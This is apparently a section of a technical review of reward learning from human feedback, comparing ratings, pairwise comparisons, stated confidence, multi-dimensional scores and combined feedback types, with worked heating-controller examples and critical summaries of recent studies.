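The algorithm is also optimistic, meaning that it adds a bonus to each estimate, capped at the top score. In the experiments the bonus was 10/√n after n episodes, which is 1 after 100 episodes and 0.1 after 10,000. The exoskeleton algorithm described earlier gives a larger bonus to unfamiliar settings, but here every episode gets the same bonus, so it affects the controller's choices only because of the cap. After 100 episodes, every kind of night with an estimated value of 2 or more counts as a 3, which gives the controller no basis for choosing among them yet. The ties disappear as the bonus shrinks.

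Elahi and colleagues measure a controller's success by its regret, which is how much less it scores in total over N episodes than the best possible controller would. They derive an upper limit on regret that grows roughly as √N. Quadrupling the number of episodes roughly doubles this limit, so the limit on average regret per episode roughly halves. Average regret therefore approaches zero as N grows.

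This result concerns the long run. It requires that the algorithm already know how likely each action is to lead to each next state, and that the scores follow the formula above. The limit contains constants so large that the researchers used the smaller bonus in their experiments. The proof also assumes that the data determine the weights for every score, which cannot hold as written because adding the same numbers to all K sets of weights leaves every probability unchanged. The usual remedy is to fix one set at zero.

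The tests used a grid of 64 squares, in which a simulated agent had to collect three coins and reach a goal while avoiding a dangerous square. A program scored each episode, giving more points for each coin and the most for finishing the task. With four or six score levels, the agent learned the task within 6,000 episodes, though more slowly when some of the scores were random. The main experiments varied the noise and the size of the bonus but included no other algorithm for comparison. They show that the method works on a small problem, but not that an agent learns faster from several score levels than from a simple verdict of success or failure. If each episode were one night of heating, 6,000 episodes would also take more than 16 years.

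### Ratings and comparisons of the same answers

Most tests of ratings against comparisons change several things at once, such as the clips, the number of judgements and the learning method. *HelpSteer2-Preference* provides a cleaner test, using language models. Its annotators rated two answers for helpfulness on a five-point scale, then marked how much better one was than the other. The researchers trained reward models on each kind of label, all starting from the same language model.

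They tried three ways of using the comparisons. In the table, d is the predicted reward of the preferred answer minus that of the other, m is the strength of the preference (1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better"), and σ is the logistic function from the Bradley-Terry model. RewardBench, the test they used, measures how often a reward model picks the better of two answers.

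| Training data | Loss | RewardBench score |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons without strength | −log σ(d) | 91.5 |
| Comparisons with strength as a margin | −log σ(d − m) | 91.5 |
| Comparisons weighted by strength | −m log σ(d) | 92.7 |
| Helpfulness ratings | Squared error | 93.0 |
| Ratings first, then weighted comparisons | Both | 93.7 |

The margin version pushes the model to score a "much better" answer at least three points ahead. The weighted version only makes the model learn more from that pair, as if it appeared three times in the data. Preference strength therefore helped in only one of the two versions. Comparisons that used strength well did about as well as ratings, and combining the two did best. That makes sense, because each kind of label held information the other lacked. For example, when two answers had the same helpfulness rating, annotators still consistently preferred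 one in 45.5% of cases.

The differences are small, and the data were cleaner than most. The researchers dropped outlying judgements, pairs on which annotators disagreed widely and pairs with no clear winner on average. The annotators had also rated both answers just before comparing them, so their comparisons may be more careful than usual. As with the robot serving drinks, better predictions did not clearly lead to better behaviour. When the researchers used the comparisons to train a chatbot directly, without a separate reward model, including the strength of each preference made almost no difference. On Arena-Hard, a test of difficult prompts, the plain, margin and weighted versions scored 52.8, 52.6 and 52.9, with a margin of error of about three points.

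A further adjustment raised the best reward model's score to 94.1, the highest of more than 140 models on 1 October 2024. Both that ranking and the language model the researchers started from are now out of date, so the scores are a poor guide to how good reward models are today. The comparison between kinds of feedback is still useful because the prompts, answers and starting model were the same for each kind.

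### When the steps on a scale are unequal

A serious objection from supporters of comparisons is that the numbers on a scale are evenly spaced, but what they stand for may not be. On an occupant's scale from 0 to 3, a drop from 3 to 2 could be a change from cosy to slightly cool, and a drop from 1 to 0 a change from cold to cold enough to freeze the pipes.

Elahi and colleagues' algorithm is the most exposed to this problem because it averages the numbers. If one heating schedule earns a 2 every night and another earns a 3 on 70% of nights and a 0 on the rest, their averages are 2.0 and 2.1. The algorithm therefore ranks the second schedule higher, even though it freezes the pipes on three nights in ten. The helpfulness ratings in *HelpSteer2-Preference* also count every step as equal, but RewardBench can't reveal any harm from that because it checks only which answer gets the higher reward,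 and stretching or squeezing the scale doesn't change the order.

Slider methods treat equal steps on the slider as equal differences in preference, up to the saturation point. The parameter α allows for people who reach the end of the slider early, but not for someone who uses the first half for trivial differences and the second half for everything else. White and colleagues' classes can have unequal widths, but those widths depend on the model's predicted returns, and the rater never says how far "OK" is from "good".

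R4 makes no assumption about the size of the steps, so it doesn't learn their size. Returns of 1, 2 and 3 for a bad, an OK and a good evening give a loss of zero, and so do returns of 1, 2 and 300. The choice between the two heating schedules depends on this spacing, which R4 leaves to the reward model's design and training.

Liu, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Boosting Feedback Efficiency of Interactive Reinforcement Learning by Adaptive Learning from Scores*, take a middle course. People score whole episodes from 0 to 10, and the method turns the scores into comparisons between every pair of episodes, so 300 scores give 44,850 pairs. It then trains on soft labels, which are closer to certainty when the scores are further apart. For two scores that differ by D, the label for the better episode is

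1 − 1 / (2(D + 2)²)

A difference of half a point gives a label of 0.92, and a difference of ten points gives 0.997. Under the Bradley-Terry model, those labels correspond to gaps in return of about 2.4 and 5.7, so a difference in score 20 times as large produces a gap only 2.3 times as large. Larger differences still count for more, but less than proportionally, which limits the damage from uneven steps and careless scoring. However, the designers chose the formula rather than measuring it from the people giving the scores.

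With a simulated teacher, the method matched or beat PEBBLE on four robot tasks, although PEBBLE used more than three times as many answers. Each score covered an episode of 250 or 300 steps, while each comparison covered two clips of 50 steps each, so a person would have watched for about as long with either method. In a small test with real users, about 300 scores were enough to teach a robot arm to press a button. The interface showed users four earlier clips with their scores and let them revise those scores, which helped them stay consistent.

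Comparisons don't automatically solve the problem of the frozen pipes. An occupant who compares single nights will prefer a 3 to a 2 and a 2 to a 0, but those preferences are consistent with either schedule being better. To find out which is better, the system would have to ask about the schedules themselves, for instance by having the occupant compare a steady month with one that had nine freezing nights. Researchers have also tried to infer the strength of a preference without rating scales, from what people would pay for the better option or how quickly they choose it.

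## The case for asking how sure people are

An occupant who says that Monday evening was better than Tuesday may be sure of it or may have almost said Tuesday. A controller that receives only the choice has to treat both cases the same way. Supporters of confidence scores would also ask "How sure are you?" and let a hesitant answer influence the controller less than a firm one.

Asking people how sure they are adds little work, because they have already made the comparison. With five levels of confidence, a choice between two evenings has ten possible answers, so it can carry up to 3.3 bits instead of one. The question also helps when two evenings are hard to tell apart, because a choice marked "very unsure" records whatever small difference the person noticed, while a tie or a skipped pair does not.

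An algorithm can use a person's confidence score in three common places. How much it gains from the score depends on the place, and the controller learns a different reward in each case.

### Three ways to use "80% sure"

Suppose the occupant picks Monday and is 80% sure. Let d be the gap between the reward model's predicted returns for Monday and Tuesday, and let P be the Bradley-Terry probability of choosing Monday. Without a confidence score, the loss is −ln P.

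The first option is a soft label of 0.8 in place of 1:

L = −0.8 ln P − 0.2 ln(1 − P)

This loss is smallest when P is exactly 0.8, which means a gap of ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39.

The second option is to weight the loss by confidence, commonly with the formula 2|p − 0.5|, which is 0 at 50% confidence and 1 at complete certainty. At 80% the weight is 0.6, and the loss becomes −0.6 ln P. The target is still a P of 1, so a wider gap always lowers the loss, but each update is smaller.

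The third option is a noise scale σ, which divides the gap before the formula turns it into a probability:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−d/σ))

A large σ flattens the curve, so the model assigns a higher probability to mistakes at any given gap. No rule links 80% to a particular σ, but a value of 1.67 makes the first update the same size as with the other two methods. The table shows the slope of the loss, which measures how strongly one answer then pushes the gap upwards.

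| Current gap | No confidence score | Soft label 0.8 | Weight 0.6 | Noise scale 1.67 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 1.39 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| 3 | 0.05 | −0.15 | 0.03 | 0.09 |

The three methods have similar effects at first but differ as the gap grows. The soft label stops widening the gap at 1.39, and narrows it if other answers have already widened it to 3, because it treats confidence as the strength of the preference. The weight and the noise scale never narrow the gap, because they treat confidence as the reliability of the answer. On that reading, the answer may be wrong, but it doesn't limit how much better Monday was.

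A soft label is right if "80% sure" means that the occupant would pick Monday eight times out of ten, which the Bradley-Terry model converts to a gap of 1.39. It gives the wrong gap when the occupant's certainty doesn't match the strength of the preference. An occupant who is 99% sure of preferring an evening that cost one cent less would produce a gap of 4.6. One who suspects that an untried night setting would be far worse, but is only 60% sure, would produce a gap of 0.41. Using confidence as a weight handles both cases more sensibly, with weights of 0.98 and 0.2, but gives the model no information about the size of either preference.

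The last row shows a side effect of the noise scale. At a gap of 3, a hesitant answer changes the model more than a fully trusted one, because the flatter curve levels off at a larger gap.

### Tuning a game controller's vibration

In *Vibrotactile Preference Learning*, Zhang, Dao and colleagues (2026) used noise scales to personalise the vibration of an Xbox controller. The same vibration may feel gentle to one person, uncomfortable to another and too faint for a third to notice. The researchers chose comparisons over ratings because ratings drift during a session, and added confidence scores because plain choices carry little information.

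Four numbers describe each vibration: its overall strength, the balance between the controller's low-frequency and high-frequency motors, the number of pulses per second, and the share of each cycle that the motors run. In each comparison, people could play two three-second vibrations as often as they liked before picking one and rating their confidence from 1 (very unsure) to 5 (very sure).

As in the exoskeleton studies, a Gaussian process estimates how much the person would like every possible setting, a quantity called the utility, f. The chance that the person chooses vibration A over B is

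P(A over B) = Φ((f(A) − f(B)) / √(2λ² + σ²))

Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, so this is a probit model. The constant λ accounts for a little noise unrelated to confidence, such as noise from imprecise motors. The noise scale σ depends on the person's confidence, and the researchers chose its values through pilot studies and simulations. The last column omits λ.

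| Confidence | Noise scale σ | Chance of this choice if its utility is higher by 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (very unsure) | 9.0 | 54% |
| 2 | 3.35 | 62% |
| 3 | 1.7 | 72% |
| 4 | 0.66 | 94% |
| 5 (very sure) | 0.01 | Nearly 100% |

After each answer, the algorithm finds the utilities that best explain all the choices so far while staying close to its starting assumptions. It then estimates the uncertainty around that solution and picks the next pair with the highest expected information gain. The person's confidence isn't available until they answer, so this selection step uses one fixed noise scale. After 40 comparisons, the algorithm recommends the setting with the highest estimated utility.

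With these noise scales, when the model rates two settings equally, the push from an answer is proportional to 1/σ, so a "very sure" answer pushes 900 times as hard as a "very unsure" one. If someone presses 5 by mistake, the model will change its other estimates a lot to fit that answer. The design therefore relies on people rarely being wrong when they feel very sure.

The same score gives the model almost no information about the size of the preference. Suppose the model is fitted to a single answer about two unrelated vibrations, whose utilities each start with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Ignoring λ, the best-fitting gap is 0.17 after "very unsure", 0.67 after a middle score of 3, and only 0.04 after "very sure". At a noise scale of 0.01, a gap of 0.04 already explains the choice almost perfectly, so a wider gap would barely improve the fit. The constant λ reduces this effect, and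 further comparisons spread the utilities out.

Thirteen people used the system and took just under 13 minutes on average to make 40 comparisons each. Each person then answered four test questions, and the model predicted 92.3% of the choices. The test was fairly easy. The questions included the setting the model rated highest against the worst of six others, the same top setting against a middling one, and that second pair again with the positions swapped. People's average confidence on these questions was 4.38 out of 5.

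Participants also tuned three favourite vibrations by hand. On average, the model ranked a person's best one above 81.2% of all possible settings, so it rated almost a fifth of them higher. Satisfaction with the recommended vibration averaged 6.54 out of 7, and workload averaged a low 3.71 out of 20. Agreement that the confidence rating had helped with decisions averaged 5.62 out of 7, the lowest and most varied of the six questionnaire results.

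None of these results shows that confidence scores improved the learning. Every participant gave them and the model always used them, so there is no group without them to compare against. Zhang and colleagues' simulation also lacked this comparison. Its simulated user always chose the better vibration, and its confidence was calculated from the difference in utility, so the scores measured only the strength of its preference.

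### Learning what a person means by "confident"

The vibration study drew on uncertainty-unified preference learning, a method developed for robots in *Towards Uncertainty Unification* (Peng, Chen and Driggs-Campbell, 2025). That method uses the same kind of probit model, with four confidence levels: "very confident", "confident", "uncertain" and "very uncertain". The two differ mainly in how they choose the noise scales.

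Peng and colleagues assume that people hesitate because two options are almost equally good. They therefore choose the gap that each answer should produce, then find the noise scale that produces it. As the noise scale grows from near zero, the best-fitting gap after one answer first rises and then falls. They use only the falling part, which avoids the tiny gap that a very small noise scale produces. "Very confident" gets the noise scale at the peak. "Confident" gets the one that produces two thirds of the peak gap, "uncertain" one third, and "very uncertain" almost nothing. For the two unrelated vibrations above, the four gaps would be about 0.77, 0.51, 0.26 and 0. The noise scale here serves the same purpose as a soft label, because it turns confidence into preference strength.

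People also differ in what they call "confident", so the method has a calibration step. The researchers show a person 50 pairs of room temperatures, with a comfort value for each temperature, and ask them to imagine that these values are their own and say how sure they would be of each choice. If the comfort values in the pairs a person labels "uncertain" differ by half of the full range on average, the method assigns "uncertain" the noise scale that produces half of the peak gap.

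This is calibration in an unusual sense, because it measures which differences a person attaches to each confidence word, not how often their "very confident" answers are right.

Confidence also affects which options the algorithm asks about next. Each judgement lowers the model's uncertainty around the judged options, and a confident judgement lowers it more. The model divides the variance at each point by G², where G starts at 1 and grows with every nearby judgement. The algorithm therefore tends to return to areas where the person hesitated. This is useful if they hesitated because the options were unfamiliar, but if the options are equally good, asking again will mostly produce more hesitation.

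In simulations, the method's reward estimates correlated more strongly with the true reward than those of three methods that learned from choices alone.

| Simulated task | Answers | Best rival | With confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfortable room temperatures | 50 | 0.909 | 0.995 |
| Places on a table where a spill would matter | 50 | 0.800 | 0.965 |
| Driving behaviour | 100 | 0.725 | 0.876 |

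On the driving task, the method needed 32 answers to reach a correlation of 0.7, about half as many as the only other method that did. But the simulated teacher again computed its confidence from the difference in reward between the options, so this method learned roughly how much better one option was, while the others learned only which was better.

Peng and colleagues also removed each part of the method in turn on the table task. Using confidence only to adjust the model's uncertainty made learning faster than ignoring confidence, but the results still varied widely between runs. Using it only for the noise scales improved accuracy and made the results much more consistent between runs. The full method did best. This test isolates the gain from confidence, but only for a teacher whose confidence directly reflects preference strength.

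The human evidence comes from eight participants, who tried three versions of the system: one without confidence scores, one with the standard noise scales, and one with noise scales calibrated for each person. In each trial, they answered 20 questions and rated the results on a scale where higher was better.

| Task | No confidence | Standard scales | Calibrated scales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teach a reward function that the researchers supplied | 5.5 | 5.0 | 7.2 |
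| Have a robot fetch an apple, 20 questions | 5.3 | 6.5 | 7.5 |
| Have a robot fetch an apple, extra questions allowed | 5.3 | About 7.5 | 8.6 |

In another task, a robot arm carried coffee across a table of objects such as electronics, snacks and toys, arranged differently for each participant. Participants rated the path of the version with calibrated scales at 7.5, and had no clear preference between the other two.

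Confidence with standard noise scales therefore clearly raised people's ratings on only one of the three tasks. On the first task, it made the learned function more accurate than using no confidence did, though people rated the result slightly lower. The calibrated version did best throughout, but it needed 50 calibration answers from each person, more than twice the number it used to learn a preference. The version without confidence got no extra answers to compensate, and in the last row of the table it never asked more than 20 questions because its uncertainty fell too quickly to trigger extra ones. Participants could also tell whether a version asked for their confidence, which may have influenced their ratings.

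Calibration could be worth the effort if each person kept using the confidence words in the same way. Peng and colleagues list inconsistent use as one way the method can fail, since people may mean one thing by "confident" when judging temperatures and another when judging a robot's path. The method also loses its benefit when someone answers "very confident" every time, because it then behaves much like one that never asks how sure people are.

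### Saving confidence for the test

Confidence scores can also help evaluate a system after it has learned. In Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026), *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation*, seven researchers in quantum algorithms compared pairs of research proposals and said how confident they were. A system adapted to each person using 15 comparisons, then predicted ten more. It learned only from the choices, but the test score weighted each comparison by 2|p − 0.5|, where p is a probability derived from the person's confidence.

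Under this rule, failing to predict a choice that someone made with 90% confidence is penalized four times as heavily as failing to predict one made with 60%. That seems fair, since a person who was only 60% confident might have chosen differently on another day. A prediction also has to be right whichever proposal comes first. The system scored 0.693 out of 1, compared with 0.642 for the best of eight other methods.

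The weighting makes this mainly a test of clear preferences. It can't show whether using confidence would have improved the learning itself, although extra information in each answer could help most when a system has as few as 15 answers per person.

### Confidence that nobody stated

Researchers can infer a person's confidence from, for example, how long they take to answer or patterns in their raw scores. Language-model researchers have good reason to do this, because their datasets contain many thousands of comparisons that people made without stating their confidence. Two recent methods infer confidence from the labels themselves.

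Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026), in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, take it from a small language model. They train this "weak" model on 30% of a dataset's human comparisons, using the Bradley-Terry formula, and have it label the other 70%. They then train a larger model on the new labels. Each pair gets a weight of

C = 2(P − 0.5)

where P is the probability that the weak model gives to the answer it prefers. If the weak model scores the preferred answer 0.1 points higher, P is 52.5% and the weight is 0.05. With a lead of 3 points, P is 95.3% and the weight is 0.91.

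A separate reward model scored replies from the trained model and from the same model before preference training. With confidence weights, the trained model's replies scored higher 69.1% of the time, averaged over three datasets, three training methods and two families of models. Human labels for the same pairs gave 65.8%, and an earlier method that uses a weak model's labels without weights gave 65.7%.

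The comparison with the earlier method overstates the effect of weighting, because that method also trains its weak model differently. In a separate test, its weak models agreed with human labels 54.9% of the time, while those of Afzali and colleagues agreed 64.8% of the time. A fairer comparison keeps the same weak model and changes only the weights. Weights from 0 to 1 gave an average of 72.7%, while weights from 0.5 to 1, which discount doubtful pairs less, gave 69.4%. Weighting also worked better than discarding all but the most confident 30% of pairs, averaging 72.3% compared with 68.5%. Each figure comes from a single run, so small differences may be due to chance.

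A model's labels can outperform people's own labels even when the two differ on a third of pairs. One possible reason is that a small model can't reproduce every annotator's mistakes, so it learns the broad pattern and is most confident where that pattern is clearest. The judge was also a reward model, though, and may share some of the weak model's biases.

The weight has the same ambiguity as a stated confidence score. The weak model gives two answers similar scores both when they are equally good and when it can't detect the difference in quality. Giving such pairs little weight makes sense in both cases if the aim is only to avoid bad labels, but the larger model then learns little about pairs that are close in quality.

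Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, estimate the reliability of the labels and of the people who gave them. (This is a different team from the Cao and colleagues who worked on residual reward models.) They use expectation-maximisation, a standard technique that alternates between guessing hidden facts and updating a model to fit the guesses. The hidden fact here is whether each label is correct. If the model being trained gives a label probability p, and its annotator is right with probability η, the chance that the label is correct is

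w = pη / (pη + (1 − p)(1 − η))

Training then uses w as a soft label, and each annotator's η moves towards the average w of their labels. If η is 0.9 and the model favours neither option in a pair, p is 0.5 and w is 0.9. If the model instead gives the label a probability p of only 0.01, w falls to 0.08.

Although w is a soft label, it acts as a measure of reliability. A fixed label of 0.8 stops pushing the model's prediction once it reaches 0.8. RE-PO recalculates w as the model learns, and w stays above p as long as η is more than one half, so training keeps pushing the prediction toward the label. The strength of the push is w − p. For the very unlikely label, this is 0.07, compared with 0.99 in ordinary training, so RE-PO almost ignores the kind of label that ordinary training pushes toward hardest. By the paper's formulas, the update reverses only when η is below one half, although the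 paper describes suspicious labels as reversing it.

The researchers added RE-PO to four training methods for two language models, both now old. They tested the resulting models on AlpacaEval 2, in which another language model compares each reply with a reference reply. RE-PO improved on the ordinary version of the method in all eight combinations of model and method, and it raised one model's length-corrected win rate from 28.5% to 35.5%.

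A simpler remedy, label smoothing, makes every label less certain by the same small amount. It beat RE-PO in two of the eight combinations, so estimating each label's reliability separately usually worked better. The gain also depended on tuning. Other values for the initial η, or for how fast it changes, lowered the win rate from 35.5% to between 30.1% and 33.4%, still above 28.5%.

Those datasets did not identify annotators, so RE-PO treated all the labels as one person's work. On MultiPref, a dataset with 227 identified annotators, RE-PO raised the two models' win rates by 3.0 and 4.4 percentage points. It rated most annotators as reliable and gave a smaller group much less weight. In a separate test with known amounts of random error added to the labels, its reliability estimates closely followed the true values.

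RE-PO assumes that every pair has one correct answer for everybody, so it handles random errors more easily than real differences in preference. In a shared house where most people like 21°C, someone who prefers 17°C would often disagree with the model, and their estimated reliability would fall. If it fell below one half, RE-PO would count their vote for a cool evening as evidence for a warm one, however sure they were.

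## The case for feedback with several dimensions

An occupant can be sure that Tuesday evening was worse than Monday evening, but the controller can't learn from that comparison whether they minded the cold, the bill or the noise of the boiler. Supporters of multi-dimensional feedback would ask about each aspect separately. Their proposal relates to an older dispute about whether a single number can express everything a controller should aim for.

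*Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) argues that a single reward can capture several objectives, and more broadly that maximising one reward could produce most or all of the abilities associated with intelligence. Its best example is AlphaZero, a program that played the board game Go and was rewarded only with +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Earlier researchers had given Go programs separate objectives for openings, tactics and endgames, and struggled to fit these together. AlphaZero learned to balance attack and defence because winning required it. The paper adds that a single reward can include weighted combinations of objectives, attitudes to risk and a person's thumbs-up. On this view, an occupant who presses one button has already weighed their objectives against each other.

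Vamplew, Smith and colleagues reply in *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021) that a board game is unusual in having one clear objective. Most tasks have conflicting goals, and the usual way to combine them, a weighted sum, rules out some reasonable compromises.

### A compromise that no weighted sum selects

Suppose three heating schedules have these scores out of 10:

| Schedule | Comfort | Savings | Equal weights | 70% weight on comfort | Lower of the two scores |
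|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always warm | 10 | 0 | 5 | 7 | 0 |
| Always off | 0 | 10 | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| Modest | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Suppose one heating schedule scores 10 for comfort and 0 for savings, a second scores 0 and 10, and a modest third scores 4 on both. If comfort has weight w and savings 1 − w, the first two score 10w and 10(1 − w). One of these is always at least 5, so no choice of weights selects the modest schedule, which always scores 4. But an occupant who can bear neither a freezing flat nor a huge bill may well want it. Vamplew and colleagues describe such options as lying in a concave region of the Pareto front, the set of options that cannot be improved on one objective without getting worse on another.

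Silver and colleagues answer this by pointing out that a designer can in principle choose a reward to induce any behaviour. The nonlinear formula in the last column of the table is such a reward. It still produces a single number, and it selects the modest schedule. The example therefore counts against weighted sums but not against scalar reward in general.

With a nonlinear formula, though, the best schedule can depend on whether the designer applies the formula to each night's scores or to the season averages. Alternating between "always warm" and "always off" averages 5 on both scores, which beats the modest schedule if the formula takes the lower of the two season averages. If it takes the lower score each night, alternating earns 0 every night and the modest schedule is better. The season version is also harder to learn, because the controller has to keep running totals in its state.

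Vamplew and colleagues also mention lexicographic preferences, in which no amount of savings can make up for any loss of comfort. No single number can represent these preferences when scores vary continuously, but if scores are whole numbers from 0 to 10, a weighted sum that gives comfort 11 times the weight of savings can.

Their more practical argument is that goals change. Suppose Monday scored 8 for comfort and 4 for savings, and Tuesday scored 5 and 8. With a 70% weight on comfort and 30% on savings, Monday ranks higher, at 6.8 to 5.9. If energy prices rise and the occupant cuts the weight on comfort to 40%, Tuesday ranks higher, at 6.8 to 5.6. A system that stored the separate scores can recalculate the ranking, while one that stored only "Monday was better" has to ask the occupant again.

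### Several scores for one evening

The simplest way to learn from separate scores is to fit one reward model to each aspect, using the same methods as for a single rating or comparison. The designer then has to combine the models' predictions. *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (Umer, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier methods for language models that combine separately learned rewards using weights. These methods produce a family of models with different trade-offs, and someone still has to pick one.

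*Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (Agnihotri, 2025) maximises one objective while keeping the others above set thresholds. In the flat, the controller could maximise savings as long as comfort is at least 3. This rules out "always off" and selects the modest schedule, which no weighted sum could select. A threshold of 5 would select "always warm", so the outcome can depend heavily on the threshold the designer chooses.

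A designer could instead average the scores before training and fit a single reward model. An evening with scores of 8 and 4 would then get the same label as one with 4 and 8, or 6 and 6. This may do no harm if the designer wants equal weights permanently, since averaging the labels gives the same reward as averaging the predictions of accurate models. But the designer can no longer change the weights, apply a threshold to a single aspect or see which aspect caused a bad score.

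### Dimensions that the model finds for itself

Umer and colleagues try to get several dimensions out of ordinary comparisons, without asking anyone for separate scores. They use a general preference model, which gives each answer from a chatbot a position (x, y) in each of k planes. In one plane, the score of answer i against answer j is

s(i, j) = yᵢxⱼ − xᵢyⱼ

The model adds the scores from all the planes and uses the logistic function to turn the total into the probability that i is preferred. This allows A to beat B, B to beat C and C to beat A. A model that gives each answer one fixed reward cannot represent such a cycle.

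During training, the chatbot writes eight answers to each prompt. For each dimension, the method calculates how far each answer beats the other seven on average, subtracts the group's mean and divides by its standard deviation. It then adds up the rescaled scores, with equal weights in the main experiments. Without rescaling, a dimension with large scores could dominate the total, and the chatbot might learn to write longer answers because length happens to raise the score on that dimension.

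A second safeguard, a "drift controller", tracks how much of the variation among answers comes from each dimension. If these shares move too far from their starting values, the controller gives less weight to the dimensions whose shares have grown and keeps the chatbot closer to its original version.

The final signal is still a weighted sum. The same rescaling gives the three heating schedules totals of 0.16 each for "always warm" and "always off" and −0.32 for the modest schedule. Rescaling can also exaggerate trivial differences. If eight evenings differ in cost by only a few cents, dividing by the standard deviation gives those cents as much influence as the whole range of comfort.

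Umer and colleagues compared their method with one that used a scalar Bradley-Terry reward model of the same size, fitted to the same dataset. Both trained Llama 3 8B, a language model that is now old. A second language model, GPT-4 Turbo, judged the results against its own answers, with a correction for length. The full method won 14.59 percentage points more often, but it differed from the baseline in three ways. Their other tests help to separate these:

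| Reward model | Dimensions | Drift controller | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | Single reward | None | 41.92% |
| General preference model | 1 | Has no effect | 44.21% |
| General preference model | 3 | Off | 52.84% |
| General preference model | 3 | On | 56.51% |

Changing the type of reward model accounts for 2.29 points, going from one dimension to three accounts for 8.63, and the drift controller accounts for 3.67. The 8.63 points include the benefit of rescaling each dimension separately. With one shared scale for all three dimensions, the full method's win rate fell to 52.34%.

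These figures come from the third pass through the training data. Without the drift controller, the three-dimensional version had reached 55.92% after the second pass, close to the best result with the controller, which was 56.84%. By the fifth pass, the version without the controller had fallen to 47.82%, while the version with it was still at 56.47%. The controller therefore mainly protects against the effects of training for too long.

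Adding more dimensions did not keep raising the win rate, which was 56.18% with four and 55.74% with six, perhaps because the extra dimensions picked up noise. Umer and colleagues suggest that the three dimensions roughly separate helpfulness from verbosity, factual accuracy from fluency, and safety from directness. But these dimensions emerged during training without anyone defining them, so a user who wants more accuracy can't be sure which weight to change. The experiments support keeping dimensions separate during training, but they don't test whether asking people for separate scores would help.

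### Several kinds of feedback about one reward

Feedback can also be richer because people give it in different ways. An occupant could set the heating by hand for an evening, compare two evenings, rate a third and switch the controller off when it behaves badly. Baur, Metz and colleagues (2026), in *MAVRL*, treat all of these as evidence about one hidden reward, R. Each kind has its own formula for how likely the feedback would be if R were the true reward. Bayes' rule multiplies them:

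P(R | feedback) ∝ P(R) · P(demonstrations | R) · P(comparisons | R) · P(ratings | R) · P(stops | R)

Comparisons follow the Bradley-Terry model, and ratings depend on which of several boundaries the return falls between. Demonstrations are more likely to contain actions that lead to high returns. For stops, the formula uses Δ, the return that an action gives up compared with the best available action. If the person hasn't yet intervened, the chance that they stop the controller at step t is

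h = 1 − exp(−λ(Δₜ + ρΔₜ₋₁ + ρ²Δₜ₋₂ + …))

A larger λ means a less patient person, and ρ controls how long earlier mistakes count. Suppose both are 0.5 and the controller gives up 1 unit of return in each of the first two quarter-hours. The person has a 39% chance of stopping it in the first quarter-hour and, if they don't, a 53% chance in the second.

Calculating this exactly would be too slow for most tasks, so MAVRL trains a neural network to estimate the reward in each situation and how uncertain that estimate is. The designer doesn't have to decide how much a rating should count compared with a demonstration, but the assumed noise levels partly determine this. For example, a larger β in the Bradley-Terry model makes each comparison count for more.

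Baur and colleagues show on a small grid that each kind of feedback has different limitations. Demonstrations determined the reward along the demonstrated route but left it uncertain across much of the grid. Comparisons gave information about more of the grid, but could lead to overestimated rewards for squares the agent often passed through. Ratings identified the goal but gave little information about its surroundings, and stops identified the dangerous areas but not where the agent should go.

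They tested the method on three grids and three standard control tasks: swinging up a jointed pendulum (Acrobot), balancing a pole on a cart (CartPole) and landing a spacecraft (LunarLander). The amounts of feedback were:

| Tasks | Comparisons | Ratings | Demonstrations | Stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grids | 64 | 64 | 1 | 256 |
| Acrobot and CartPole | 256 | 256 | 4 | 64 |
| LunarLander | 256 | 256 | 32 | 256 |

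In the main test, the combined version received all of this feedback, so on the grids it had 385 items while the version with only comparisons had 64. The researchers therefore ran a second test that gave every version the same number of items, 64 on most tasks and 256 on LunarLander. In the scores below, 0 is random behaviour and 100 is roughly what a controller achieves when trained on the true reward.

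| Task | Best single kind | All four | Best single kind, equal total | All four, equal total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid with a cliff | 84.1 (stops) | 100.0 | 61.6 (ratings) | 61.9 |
| Grid with sparse rewards | 95.0 (demonstrations) | 100.0 | 70.0 (comparisons) | 52.9 |
| Grid with a trap | 78.3 (comparisons) | 95.3 | 74.5 (comparisons) | 46.3 |
| Acrobot | 99.7 (demonstrations) | 97.9 | 99.8 (ratings or stops) | 99.8 |
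| CartPole | 100.0 (ratings) | 100.0 | 100.0 (any) | 100.0 |
| LunarLander | 115.7 (demonstrations) | 93.5 | 115.7 (demonstrations) | 112.4 |

Most of the advantage of using all four kinds disappears when the total amount of feedback is equal. Some of the grid results varied widely between runs, but the deficit on the grid with a trap is clear. Baur and colleagues conclude that the gains persist with equal totals, mainly on the control tasks, but a single kind of feedback was enough there. On every grid, a well-chosen pair of kinds did better than all four together. Demonstrations and ratings together scored 99.1 on the grid with a cliff and 88.2 on the one with sparse rewards, and comparisons and ratings together scored 75.5 on the grid with a trap.

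Learning one reward from all kinds of feedback together worked much better than fitting a separate reward model to each kind and averaging the results. Averaging did worse because separately trained models produce rewards on different scales. It scored 54.9 on the grid with a cliff and 59.9 on LunarLander.

Combining several kinds of feedback also protected against bad feedback. When the researchers made the comparisons far noisier than the method assumed, the score on the grid with sparse rewards fell from 80 to 20 for the version that used only comparisons, and from 100 to 90 for the combined version. Bad ratings or stops hurt the combined version about as little, but bad demonstrations cut its score to 50.

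All of this feedback was simulated. Except in the tests with bad feedback, the simulated teacher largely followed the same formulas that MAVRL uses to interpret feedback. Real people may stop a controller for reasons unrelated to its past mistakes.

The best kind of feedback also depends on how much of it a person will give. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) measured how far each kind narrows the possible rewards, assuming the answers contain no mistakes. With five items of each kind, demonstrations narrowed them most, because one good demonstration implies that the chosen behaviour beats many alternatives. With unlimited feedback, comparisons did best, because they can cover any pair of behaviours, including bad ones that a skilled demonstrator would never show.

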